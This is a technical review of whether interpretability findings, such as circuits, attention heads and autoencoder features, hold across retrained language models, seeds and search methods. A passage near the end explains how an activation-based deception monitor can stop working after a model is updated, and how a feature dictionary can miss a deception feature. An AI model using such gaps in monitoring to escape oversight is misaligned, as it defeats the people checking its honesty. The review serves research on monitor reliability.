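An attention pattern shows where a head gathers information, but not what the head does with it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe "mover" heads in GPT-2, which raise the probability of a word they attend to, and "negative mover" heads, which lower it. A mover and a negative mover that both attended to the name "Mary" would get a high similarity score despite their opposite effects.

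A low score doesn't establish that two runs use different algorithms, either. A job that one head does in one run may be split between two heads in another, or done in a different layer. Comparisons between runs can therefore lead to three findings, each needing different evidence.

| Finding | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| Same component | Heads in the same layer have the same attention pattern and the same effect on later layers and the output |
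| Same role in another place | Heads in different layers, or different numbers of heads, produce the same intermediate result, and later steps use it in the same way |
| Different algorithm | The runs compute different intermediate results or combine them differently, after allowing for changes of place and coordinates |

The attention scores cover only half of the first row. They show that many heads in early layers have counterparts with similar attention patterns, but not whether those counterparts have the same effects.

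### Heads that appear on time but in different layers

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways circuits in two models can correspond. They may do the same thing, form at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space or activation space. Trott thinks only the first is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as implementing the same function.

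Trott then examined timing and position for *previous-token heads*, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. The models were Pythia language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. On a text of n tokens, the score for a head is the average weight it gives to the preceding token:

R = (1/(n−1)) Σ A(i, i−1), for i from 2 to n,

where A(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories at 16 points during training.

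Strong previous-token heads typically appeared around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest score in every model at every step explained 95% of the variance. Most of the 16 points in training were at or before step 1,000, so the study gives much more detail about when the heads appeared than about what happened to them afterwards. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

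The layer where the heads formed varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, previous-token heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the layer showed little consistency beyond some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attended and did not test how the models used them.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern for heads that help to settle the meaning of ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The researchers looked for heads that attended from the ambiguous noun to the word that settled its meaning, here "marinated" or "friendly". In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the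 seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

The two studies may have found many of the same heads. Both used the same nine runs, and in Rivière and Trott's sentences the helpful word came immediately before the noun. Rivière and Trott examined this possibility using two layer 3 heads that stood out in the standard version of the model. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the stronger head attended mainly to "of", as a previous-token head would, while the other still attended to "friendly". Neither head reliably attended to the helpful word when it was a verb or appeared elsewhere in the sentence.

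Rivière and Trott also disabled these two heads in the standard model. They measured how well differences between the model's activations for a word in two sentences matched people's ratings of how related the word's meanings were. Disabling the two heads weakened this match more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. The head that still attended to "friendly" mattered more early in training, and the stronger head mattered more later. Even the intact model explained only 15% of the variance in the ratings. They didn't repeat the test on the layer-4 heads in other seeds, so those heads probably have the same role, but this is unconfirmed.

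Biderman and colleagues cite this variation to argue that mechanisms should be described at a level that stays the same across models, rather than by naming a particular neuron in a particular layer.

### Coordinates that differ by a rotation

Two runs can also hold the same information along different directions in their residual streams, in which case a tool built for one will fail on the other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that independently trained models differ mainly in this way, and that one matrix per pair of models can correct the difference. The study has a single author and covers two small models. One is a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that processes bracket sequences, and the other is Pythia with 70 million parameters, for which McCann compared nine seeds.

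McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one Pythia run and used it to reconstruct the activations of the other runs. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the mean activation and negative for anything worse. In the later layers, scores on these runs were negative, and the lowest layer average was −2.11.

The correction uses activations from both models on the same text. Let A₁ and A₂ be tables of these activations, with one row per token and each model's average subtracted. The method, called orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation R, possibly with a reflection, that minimises

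‖A₂R − A₁‖,

where ‖…‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When McCann applied R to the second model's activations, the first model's autoencoder reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

The fitted rotations looked random. For any rotation in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where I is the identity matrix and tr(R) is the trace of R. The trace is close to zero for a typical random rotation, so the distance from the identity should be about √(2d). With Pythia's 512 dimensions that is 32.00, and the average over the fitted rotations was 31.99. The angles through which they turned also followed the distribution expected for random rotations. This makes sense if the random starting weights give each run its own coordinates, and a change of coordinates alone doesn't change the algorithm.

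However, the fitting method can only return a rotation or reflection, even if the two models are related in some other way, so the evidence depends on how well the rotated activations match. Reconstruction is an easy test to pass. In the bracket model, the autoencoder explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations. It did only slightly better on rotated activations from other runs, at 0.976 to 0.990. Good reconstruction after rotation shows that the main directions of variation line up, but it gives little information about individual features.

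A stricter test is whether a feature activates on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation between features' activity in two runs was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore accounts for some of the difference between runs but leaves much of it unexplained.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When each run had its own autoencoder, at least 99% of the features in intermediate layers had a counterpart in another run with a fairly similar output direction, even without any correction. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should have turned these directions too, so they should have matched only after the correction.

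The bracket models also show that runs can compute the same function but divide the work differently among their components. McCann aligned the runs as well as possible, then used the effect of disabling each of ten components in one run to predict the effects in another. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, even though these runs had identical input and output weights and most pairs gave nearly identical outputs. The components in different runs are therefore not interchangeable, but this test can't tell whether different components carry out the same steps or the steps themselves differ.

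Coordinates also shift within a single run. McCann trained an autoencoder on one Pythia run at step 3,000 and applied it to the same run at step 143,000. Explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. Applying an old tool to a later version of the same model can therefore cause the same problem as applying it to a model trained from a different seed.

### One task in two model families

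To compare algorithms, researchers have to trace how components work together. They have done this most thoroughly for indirect-object identification, the task of continuing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, and Merullo and colleagues found the same main steps in GPT-2 medium:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. These include duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, and induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the earlier copy.
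2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its probability.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found these steps in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied one run of each size, so their results cover scale and training time but not different seeds. The circuits in the two families differ in some details.

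| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that lower a name's probability | Attend to all the names and reduce the correct name's lead | One head attends to the repeated name and lowers its probability | Lower the repeated name's probability, which helps the correct name |
| Duplicate-token heads | Present | Present | Absent at 160 million parameters, present in larger models |

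Sun and Toneva summarise such studies as finding one circuit in GPT-2 and another in Pythia. That is right if the description includes these details, but the models don't always divide by family. In the first row of the table, GPT-2 medium is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small. If we describe the algorithm only by its three steps, both families use the same one.

The heads that carry out these steps can change while the steps remain. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one head in layer 4 began to act as a mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's performance on the task did not decline, and other heads could take over. To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues calculated how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type. The share was above 70% for the final step and generally above 50%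 for the others. These shares stayed fairly steady during training and did not shift dramatically when individual heads gained or lost a role.

If roles can move between heads within one run, it is not surprising that they end up in different heads in different runs. The result is less conclusive about the algorithm, because the heads that the researchers could classify account for only just over 50% of the effect at that step. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

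A second task that Merullo and colleagues studied suggests what a different algorithm might look like. GPT-2 medium is given a description of a table holding a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the pencil's colour. Some heads again detect the repeated word ("pencil"), and mover heads again copy the answer. But between these steps, "content gatherer" heads pass on information about which object the question concerns, so the movers receive a signal about what to copy instead of what to avoid.

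Despite this reversal, 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) were the same in both tasks. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but their signal was too unfocused to help. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for names, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

Two runs could differ in the same way on a single task. If one solved the name task by marking the name to avoid and the other by marking the name to copy, they would use different algorithms at this level of description, even if most of their heads matched. The permutation-tracking models showed that runs of one design can learn different algorithms, but those models were trained specially on a single task. To test whether this also happens in ordinary language models, researchers would have to trace the circuit for one task in several seeds of the same model and compare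 the signals passed between heads.

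## Searching one trained network for several explanations

When two retrained models seem to use different circuits, the difference may come from the search for circuits and not from the models. To find out how much the search alone can change the result, researchers search one trained network for as many explanations as they can find. In a very small network, they can list them all.

### Every explanation of an XOR network

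Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it in two ways. The first search starts with the circuit:

1. List every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output.
2. Run each one alone, with everything else deleted, and keep those that answer every input correctly.
3. In each remaining circuit, go through the neurons layer by layer and find every logic gate ("and", "or" and so on) that fits their activations.

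The second search starts with the algorithm:

1. Choose a formula for XOR.
2. Assign its intermediate values to groups of neurons in every possible way.
3. Keep the assignments with an IIA of 1, which means that the network and the formula agree after every swap.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second search found 159 perfect assignments for only two candidate formulas, with at least one for each.

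One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations partly because activations can take many values, and researchers must choose which count as 0 and which as 1. Méloux and colleagues describe another XOR network in which one neuron was least active when both inputs were 1 and most active when both were 0. This neuron computes "not both" if the boundary is set at −0.003 and "neither" if it is set at 0.321.

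Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise when the network runs normally. In one circuit of the same network, the output neuron takes input from two earlier neurons, and one of the four possible combinations of their values never occurs. The first search counts gates that differ only on that combination as separate interpretations. The second search is stricter because it swaps activations between inputs, which can produce the missing combination.

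Méloux and colleagues also tested this network against all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four passed. All four begin by computing "and" and "or", or their opposites. One is "or, but not both", another is the same formula with some 0s and 1s reversed, and the remaining two add a redundant step. "One without the other" is not among them. If we ignore reversed labels and redundant steps, this network has a single algorithm that we can place in several sets of neurons. The large counts therefore mostly reflect how many descriptions pass the tests, rather than how many algorithms a network could be running.

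As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

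Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and showed no clear change after that. They had expected a network computing more gates to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare components for alternative explanations. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that recurrent networks from different training runs had more similar dynamics when the task was harder.

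Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and searched its last few layers, which are almost as small as the XOR network. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to each of them, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The ambiguity therefore remained with realistic data. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the part searched is large.

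### Two circuits in GPT-2 that hardly overlap

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can steer a search away from circuits they have already found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. It treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and layers of ordinary neurons. Each of the roughly 32,500 edges carries one node's output to the input of a later node.

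Most circuit searches replace the signals on unused edges with signals from a different sentence, which can still carry a lot of information. Chen and colleagues looked instead for what they call a *sheaf*, a set of edges that matters to the full model and can also do the task alone, with the signal on every other edge set to zero. Their search leaves the model's weights as they are and uses gradient descent to adjust pₑ, the probability of keeping each edge e. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

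- the error on the task when only the kept edges carry signals;
- the average of pₑ over all edges, which favours small sheaves;
- a term that favours sheaves whose removal ruins the rest of the model's performance;
- an overlap penalty, (1/|E|) Σ pₑ, where E is the set of all edges and the sum covers only edges that earlier sheaves used.

Two of the resulting sheaves, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, scored the right name above the other name in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges that either one used. This overlap is very low, but it is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other benchmarks, mostly about grammar, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5% to 11%.

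Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches, with and without the penalty.

| How the searches differed | Edges in all 20 sheaves | Edges in at least one | Average size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| Random start and overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.59% |

The penalty makes surprisingly little difference, so most of the variety comes from the random start of the search. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core. But the intersection of 20 sets is bound to be small, and these sets overlap far more than random ones would. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edge, and would cover about 14,000 edges in total, about twice as many as the sheaves did. The 11 common edges alone were also enough to produce the right name in more than 90% of sentences.

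### A chain of three edges

Chen and colleagues tested subsets of those 11 edges and found a sheaf with only three. These edges connect the input to the first layer of ordinary neurons, that layer to one attention head near the end of the model, and that head to the output. Alone, they produced the right name 86.7% of the time.

To test whether the three edges were necessary, Chen and colleagues removed them from the otherwise complete model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. This is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the chain. The second removal must lower accuracy by affecting other routes through the same components.

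When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using any of the three edges, it found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy, but it succeeded again when they split the task into two by the order of the names. They take this as evidence that even the three-edge core is essential only when we treat the two orders as one task.

But splitting the task also makes it easier, because when the names are always in the same order, a circuit can succeed by choosing the name in a fixed position. The new sheaves may have worked this way, so their existence does not show that GPT-2 has a second method for the full task that avoids the three edges.

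### The effect of a stricter criterion

How much two circuits overlap depends on what the search requires them to preserve. Chen and colleagues showed this with Edge Pruning, another method that uses gradient descent to choose edges. One set of searches required a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, while another required it only to do the name task.

| What the circuit had to preserve | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one |
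|---|---|---|---|
| All next-token probabilities | 0.34 | 226 | 787 |
| The task only | 0.064 | 35 | 644 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first criterion makes the method look more stable than it is, because it favours edges that maintain the output in general and have little to do with names. Some of the 226 common edges are probably of this kind. But an identification problem would also produce this result. A circuit that only has to rank two names can get every other token wrong, and many circuits can meet that standard. Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the model's behaviour rules some of them out.

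Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits with little overlap. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output scores. If there are more sets of edges than distinguishable outputs, two sets must add up to nearly the same result. With enough sets, two that give nearly the same result will also share few edges.

This argument works only under very favourable conditions. The simplified graph in the proof gives GPT-2 small only 156 edges, and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. That is too few to guarantee a match once a test measures 156 output scores, such as one for each of 156 sentences. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, so the theorem has to assume that they agree with the full model as well.

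### When different circuits do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges also behave differently. They used a copying task in which the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. Four versions of the task used words of different frequency, from rarer to more common, and a fifth used a natural mixture. The rule for finding the answer was the same in all five. They searched for a circuit three times per version in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

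The main search method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's signal with the one from a sequence without the repetition, and drops the edge if the model's output hardly changes. When two routes carry the same information, the method can drop either one as long as the other remains, and a tiny difference in the data may decide which it drops.

Circuits for different word frequencies had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated searches on the same frequency. The table shows three of the five models. For the last two columns, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that the method selected for only one version of the task, added them to the core that all five versions shared, and measured how much accuracy rose on that version and on the others.

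| Parameters | Overlap, same frequency | Overlap, different frequencies | Gain on the edges' own version | Gain on other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Edges that seemed to specialise in rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five versions alone recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that circuits differed in their edges but worked well across word frequencies.

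To check whether these tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling ordinary neurons damaged only the recall. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

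This is good evidence that which mechanism the network uses for the copying task does not depend on word frequency. It is weaker evidence for the title's "one mechanism", because any correct method of copying should work on both rare and common words, so two circuits could pass the transfer test while copying in different ways.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations at the last token between sequences with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, and whether the two sequences came from the same frequency band made almost no difference. But the swaps worked best in the last quarter of the network, where the model has probably already found the answer. They therefore show that the answer has the same format for rare and common words, but reveal less about the steps that led to it.

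Circuits vary less if we describe them by their components rather than by the connections between them. Chen and colleagues found that pairs of sheaves had far more components than edges in common, partly because their search did not reward using fewer components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the heads known to carry out copying were concentrated in the core that all versions shared. However, GPT-2 medium's circuits for names and colours showed that circuits can share components without sharing an algorithm.

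A coarser test can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the test kept all of its components' outgoing connections instead of only those the search had selected.

### One circuit that contains two mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to treat one circuit as one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and saying what a box contains after a text such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". They measured how much of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right answer each circuit recovered, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

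| Examples used in the search | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed examples scored at least as well as the specialised circuits did on their own tasks, so a researcher who did not know about the mixture would have had no reason to suspect it. Of its edges, 15% belonged only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 28% to both. The method averages each edge's importance over all the examples, so it returns one circuit however many mechanisms the examples involve.

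The same thing may happen within what we call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each of four tasks, for example with two or three people in the sentence, or with a question about a different box. They found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

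The seven failures are the clearest candidates for different mechanisms. A one-way success is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other's whole mechanism and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Edge overlap was a poor predictor of which pairs would fail. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs in which both did.

Rai and colleagues then tried to separate the mechanisms before searching for circuits. They grouped the examples by which edges seemed important for each one, then found a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two variants without using labels for which variant each example came from. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

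These findings are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, because changing how common the words are does not change the copying rule, whereas changing which box the question is about may change how the model finds the answer. In both studies, testing each circuit on the other circuit's examples was more informative than comparing the two circuits' edges.

### Does the search find a mechanism or build one?

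There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose about 1,200 edges out of 32,500. A gradient-based search through them resembles training, even though the weights never change. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough alignment map can make any suitable algorithm fit a network. A flexible enough choice of edges might likewise assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

The three-edge chain may be an example. An attention head normally uses information from earlier layers to decide which words to attend to. In this sheaf, the head receives only the content it passes on. It can't tell one position from another, so it must spread its attention evenly over the sentence, and a name that occurs twice counts twice. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the probability of the names it attends to. It would therefore lower the repeated name's probability more, leaving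 the other name ahead.

If this is how the chain works, it solves the task by counting names. That would be a different algorithm from the one researchers have traced in GPT-2, where earlier heads detect the repeated name and send a signal that steers later heads away from it. The full model may never count names, since the head receives many other signals when they aren't set to zero, and removing any one edge of the chain doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

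Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves are not just backup routes, because several are active while the model runs normally. As evidence that the edges matter, they report that removing sheaf A from the full model reduces accuracy to 46%, close to guessing. But removing A leaves 93% of sheaf B's edges in place. If B were an independent mechanism at work in the full model, we might expect the model to still perform the task.

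The 96 edges that A and B share could explain why it doesn't. They probably include the three edges of the chain, and removing those alone brings the full model down to 31%. If so, the test shows that a few shared edges are important but gives little information about the thousand or so edges that make A different from B. The search also rewards sheaves whose removal does damage, so a low score after removal is partly due to the search.

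These results don't show that every circuit is an artefact of the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the activations of the model restricted to an ACDC circuit with those of the full model, and found them very similar in every Pythia model. Their method fills the unused edges with signals from a similar sequence, so the components still receive familiar kinds of input. They repeated the transfer test with a method that ranks edges using gradients. They did not repeat it with searches like Chen and colleagues', which use gradient descent to choose a set of edges and are the most open to the objection.

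Running the edge search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights could show how much of its success comes from the search itself. Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of test on alignment maps and found that they could reach perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) without a trained model. If an edge search also succeeded on an untrained GPT-2, its success on the trained one would be poor evidence that training had produced the mechanism it found.

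### Feature dictionaries that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders don't require choosing edges, but they have a similar problem. Researchers often hope that an autoencoder's dictionary lists the features the model uses. Paulo and Belrose tested this by comparing dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used for training.

The features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to maximize total similarity. Every feature has two lists of weights, one for detecting it and one for writing it back into the activations. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by either list gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two dictionaries for a layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their features. The 30%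 they found for Llama 3 8B comes from dictionaries with 131,000 features each.

The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature assigned to it in another run responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

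The fraction of shared features fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which limits the number of active features with a penalty instead of a fixed quota, was more stable. Earlier studies of this type, using smaller dictionaries on GPT-2, found that more than 90% of features were shared. The 30% figure therefore applies only to one combination of model and method.

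Two dictionaries with different features also don't have to contradict each other. If one has a feature for legal citations and the other doesn't, the second may be incomplete. Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible subspaces, which suggests that the two may instead divide the same information in different ways. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

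### If an explanation only has to be useful

Perhaps an explanation does not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do and allows people to control it. They recount a dispute in which critics warned that distributed alignment search could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still predicted the model's behaviour and could be used to change it.

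In some cases this reply is enough. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The XOR formulas that differ only by reversed labels also make the same predictions, so choosing one over the other will never mislead anyone.

Prediction is a harder test of an explanation on inputs that the researcher did not use. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for questions about the first item in a list of boxes. In Qwen2.5 7B, it recovered 0.93 of the preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Testing only questions about the first item would have made the circuit look reliable. The copying circuits passed a comparable test, since they worked about equally well on rare and common words. How well an explanation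 predicts therefore depends on the range of inputs, so people who rely on it have to state that range.

Cutting connections can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs. Sheaves A and B both choose the right name in every test sentence. But deleting the edges that belong only to A should stop the model from doing the task if A is the mechanism, and do no harm if B is. If the three-edge chain were the mechanism, cutting any one of its edges should also stop the task, but it barely affects the full model. An engineer could not disable a behaviour by cutting such a chain.

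Other uses require a complete explanation. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features and then checking a safety property, such as that the model never lies. Researchers can steer a model towards a topic if one dictionary contains a suitable feature. But to conclude that a model has no feature for deception, they would need to know that their dictionary had not missed one. In the Pythia experiment, a single dictionary missed many interpretable features that another run found.

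## How to check whether an explanation holds beyond one run

A researcher can study a single model and show that it finds the right name by suppressing the repeated one. To show that models trained like it do the same, the researcher needs a sample of runs, because the claim covers a population of runs, most of which nobody has trained. Psychology calls research that describes an individual case *idiographic* and research that looks for general laws *nomothetic*. Trott applies these terms to interpretability and thinks it mostly aims at general laws.

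Biderman and colleagues describe a similar confusion in data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible for it. Data has more influence when it comes late in training, so an example that mattered a great deal in one run may matter much less on average across retrainings with reshuffled data. Some methods estimate an example's effect in the actual run and others estimate its average effect over retrainings, but researchers often conflate the two.

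### What a safety monitor needs

Suppose a company deploys a language model with a monitor that reads its activations and raises an alarm when they indicate deception. The company needs evidence that the monitor works on the deployed weights, for the kinds of input the model will receive. It doesn't need to check whether retrained copies of the model would work the same way, because the answer wouldn't affect the monitor's accuracy on the deployed model.

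That evidence no longer applies once the company retrains the model. The new model may use the same algorithm but store its features along different directions, or use heads in different layers. Further training of the old model can cause the same problem. McCann found that an autoencoder from one point in a run failed at a later point. The company therefore has to refit and retest the monitor after each update. Engineers can use a general claim to decide what to look for in the new model and to estimate how likely they are to find it.

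Bali and colleagues say that scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps up with AI systems as they grow more capable, requires circuits that are stable across training runs. That is too strong for a monitor fitted to one fixed model, but reasonable for a monitoring method that has to keep working after the model is updated. They also say that a circuit from a model trained on data about a disease should not be taken as an explanation of the disease unless it recurs across random starting weights. Even a circuit that recurs could be a product of the architecture rather than the disease.

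### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first:

1. State the explanation, its level of detail and the inputs it covers.
2. Work out what you should observe if it is right but not if a rival explanation is right.
3. Repeat the search on the same model, with new seeds and settings for the method.
4. Apply the same analysis to networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as networks with random weights.
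5. Retrain the model with new seeds, then with new data orders and architectures.
6. Report how many runs agree, and what you counted as agreement.

A claim about one model needs only the first four steps, none of which involves retraining it.

### Fixing the claim in advance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends stating which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. For a circuit that completes sentences with a name, the questions might be which name the model gives a higher probability after particular interventions. The explanation might have to be a set of edges, and the error might be the share of wrong predictions. Whether an explanation is unique depends on all three choices. Removing questions cannot reduce the number of exact explanations, because every explanation that correctly answers the full list also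 correctly answers the shorter one.

Researchers also need to choose an explanation's level of detail before they compare models. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may choose any level afterwards, any two models with the same outputs can count as equivalent. Part of the proof constructs a third network that runs both models side by side and averages their outputs, so each model is a valid simplified description of that network.

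The rule for comparing models also affects the conclusion, as Sheng and Fu (2026) showed in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu chose among tied heads at random, the overlap fell sharply. A fixed rule for breaking ties can pick the same heads in both models even when the scores don't favour them. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to a random baseline. A researcher who chose the comparison rule after seeing these results could report either a shared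 circuit or two different ones.

### Predictions that rivals do not share

The patching and probe signatures for permutation tracking are good examples of the second step, because the researchers derived them for four rival algorithms before looking at the models. Sheng and Fu's work on proofs is another example. Some of their tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from the same facts. The circuits for combined proofs included components missing from the corresponding single-rule circuits. Disabling these extra components should damage only the combined proofs if they combine the rules, but both kinds of proof if they do general-purpose work. In the sparse model, after a final stage of reinforcement learning, disabling them lowered accuracy on the combined proofs and left it largely intact on the single-rule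 ones.

When rival explanations make the same predictions, the solution depends on why they agree. According to *The Dead Salmons*, probes and other methods that only observe activations often leave too many explanations possible, and it helps to restrict which explanations are allowed. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the task, researchers need more varied interventions.

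### Repeating the search on the same model

Some of a sparse autoencoder's features change with its random seed, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting the share that recur across seeds along with the reconstruction error. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be more stable than rare ones.

Changing only the seed may not be enough. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices a researcher makes in a circuit search, including the objective, the method of ablation, the measure of success and the prompts. The resulting circuits were structurally more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. But their functional agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

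This result conflicts with the conclusion of Bayat Makou and colleagues that circuits with different edges perform the same function. But they mainly changed the words in the prompts and kept the search settings fixed, while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the settings. It shows that a search can look reliable until someone changes a setting to another reasonable value. It covers only one model and one task, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

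Combining many searches can produce a more stable circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most repeats. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that reruns the search with random deletions, includes a component only if it appears often enough, and leaves borderline cases undecided. Across 40 repeats of this procedure for each of 100 image categories, pairs of circuits shared on average 97.3% of the components that either one contained.

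However, a stable circuit may not be the only valid one. If two routes through a network can each do the task and each search picks one at random, both may fall below the threshold. The combined circuit would then consistently leave out both routes.

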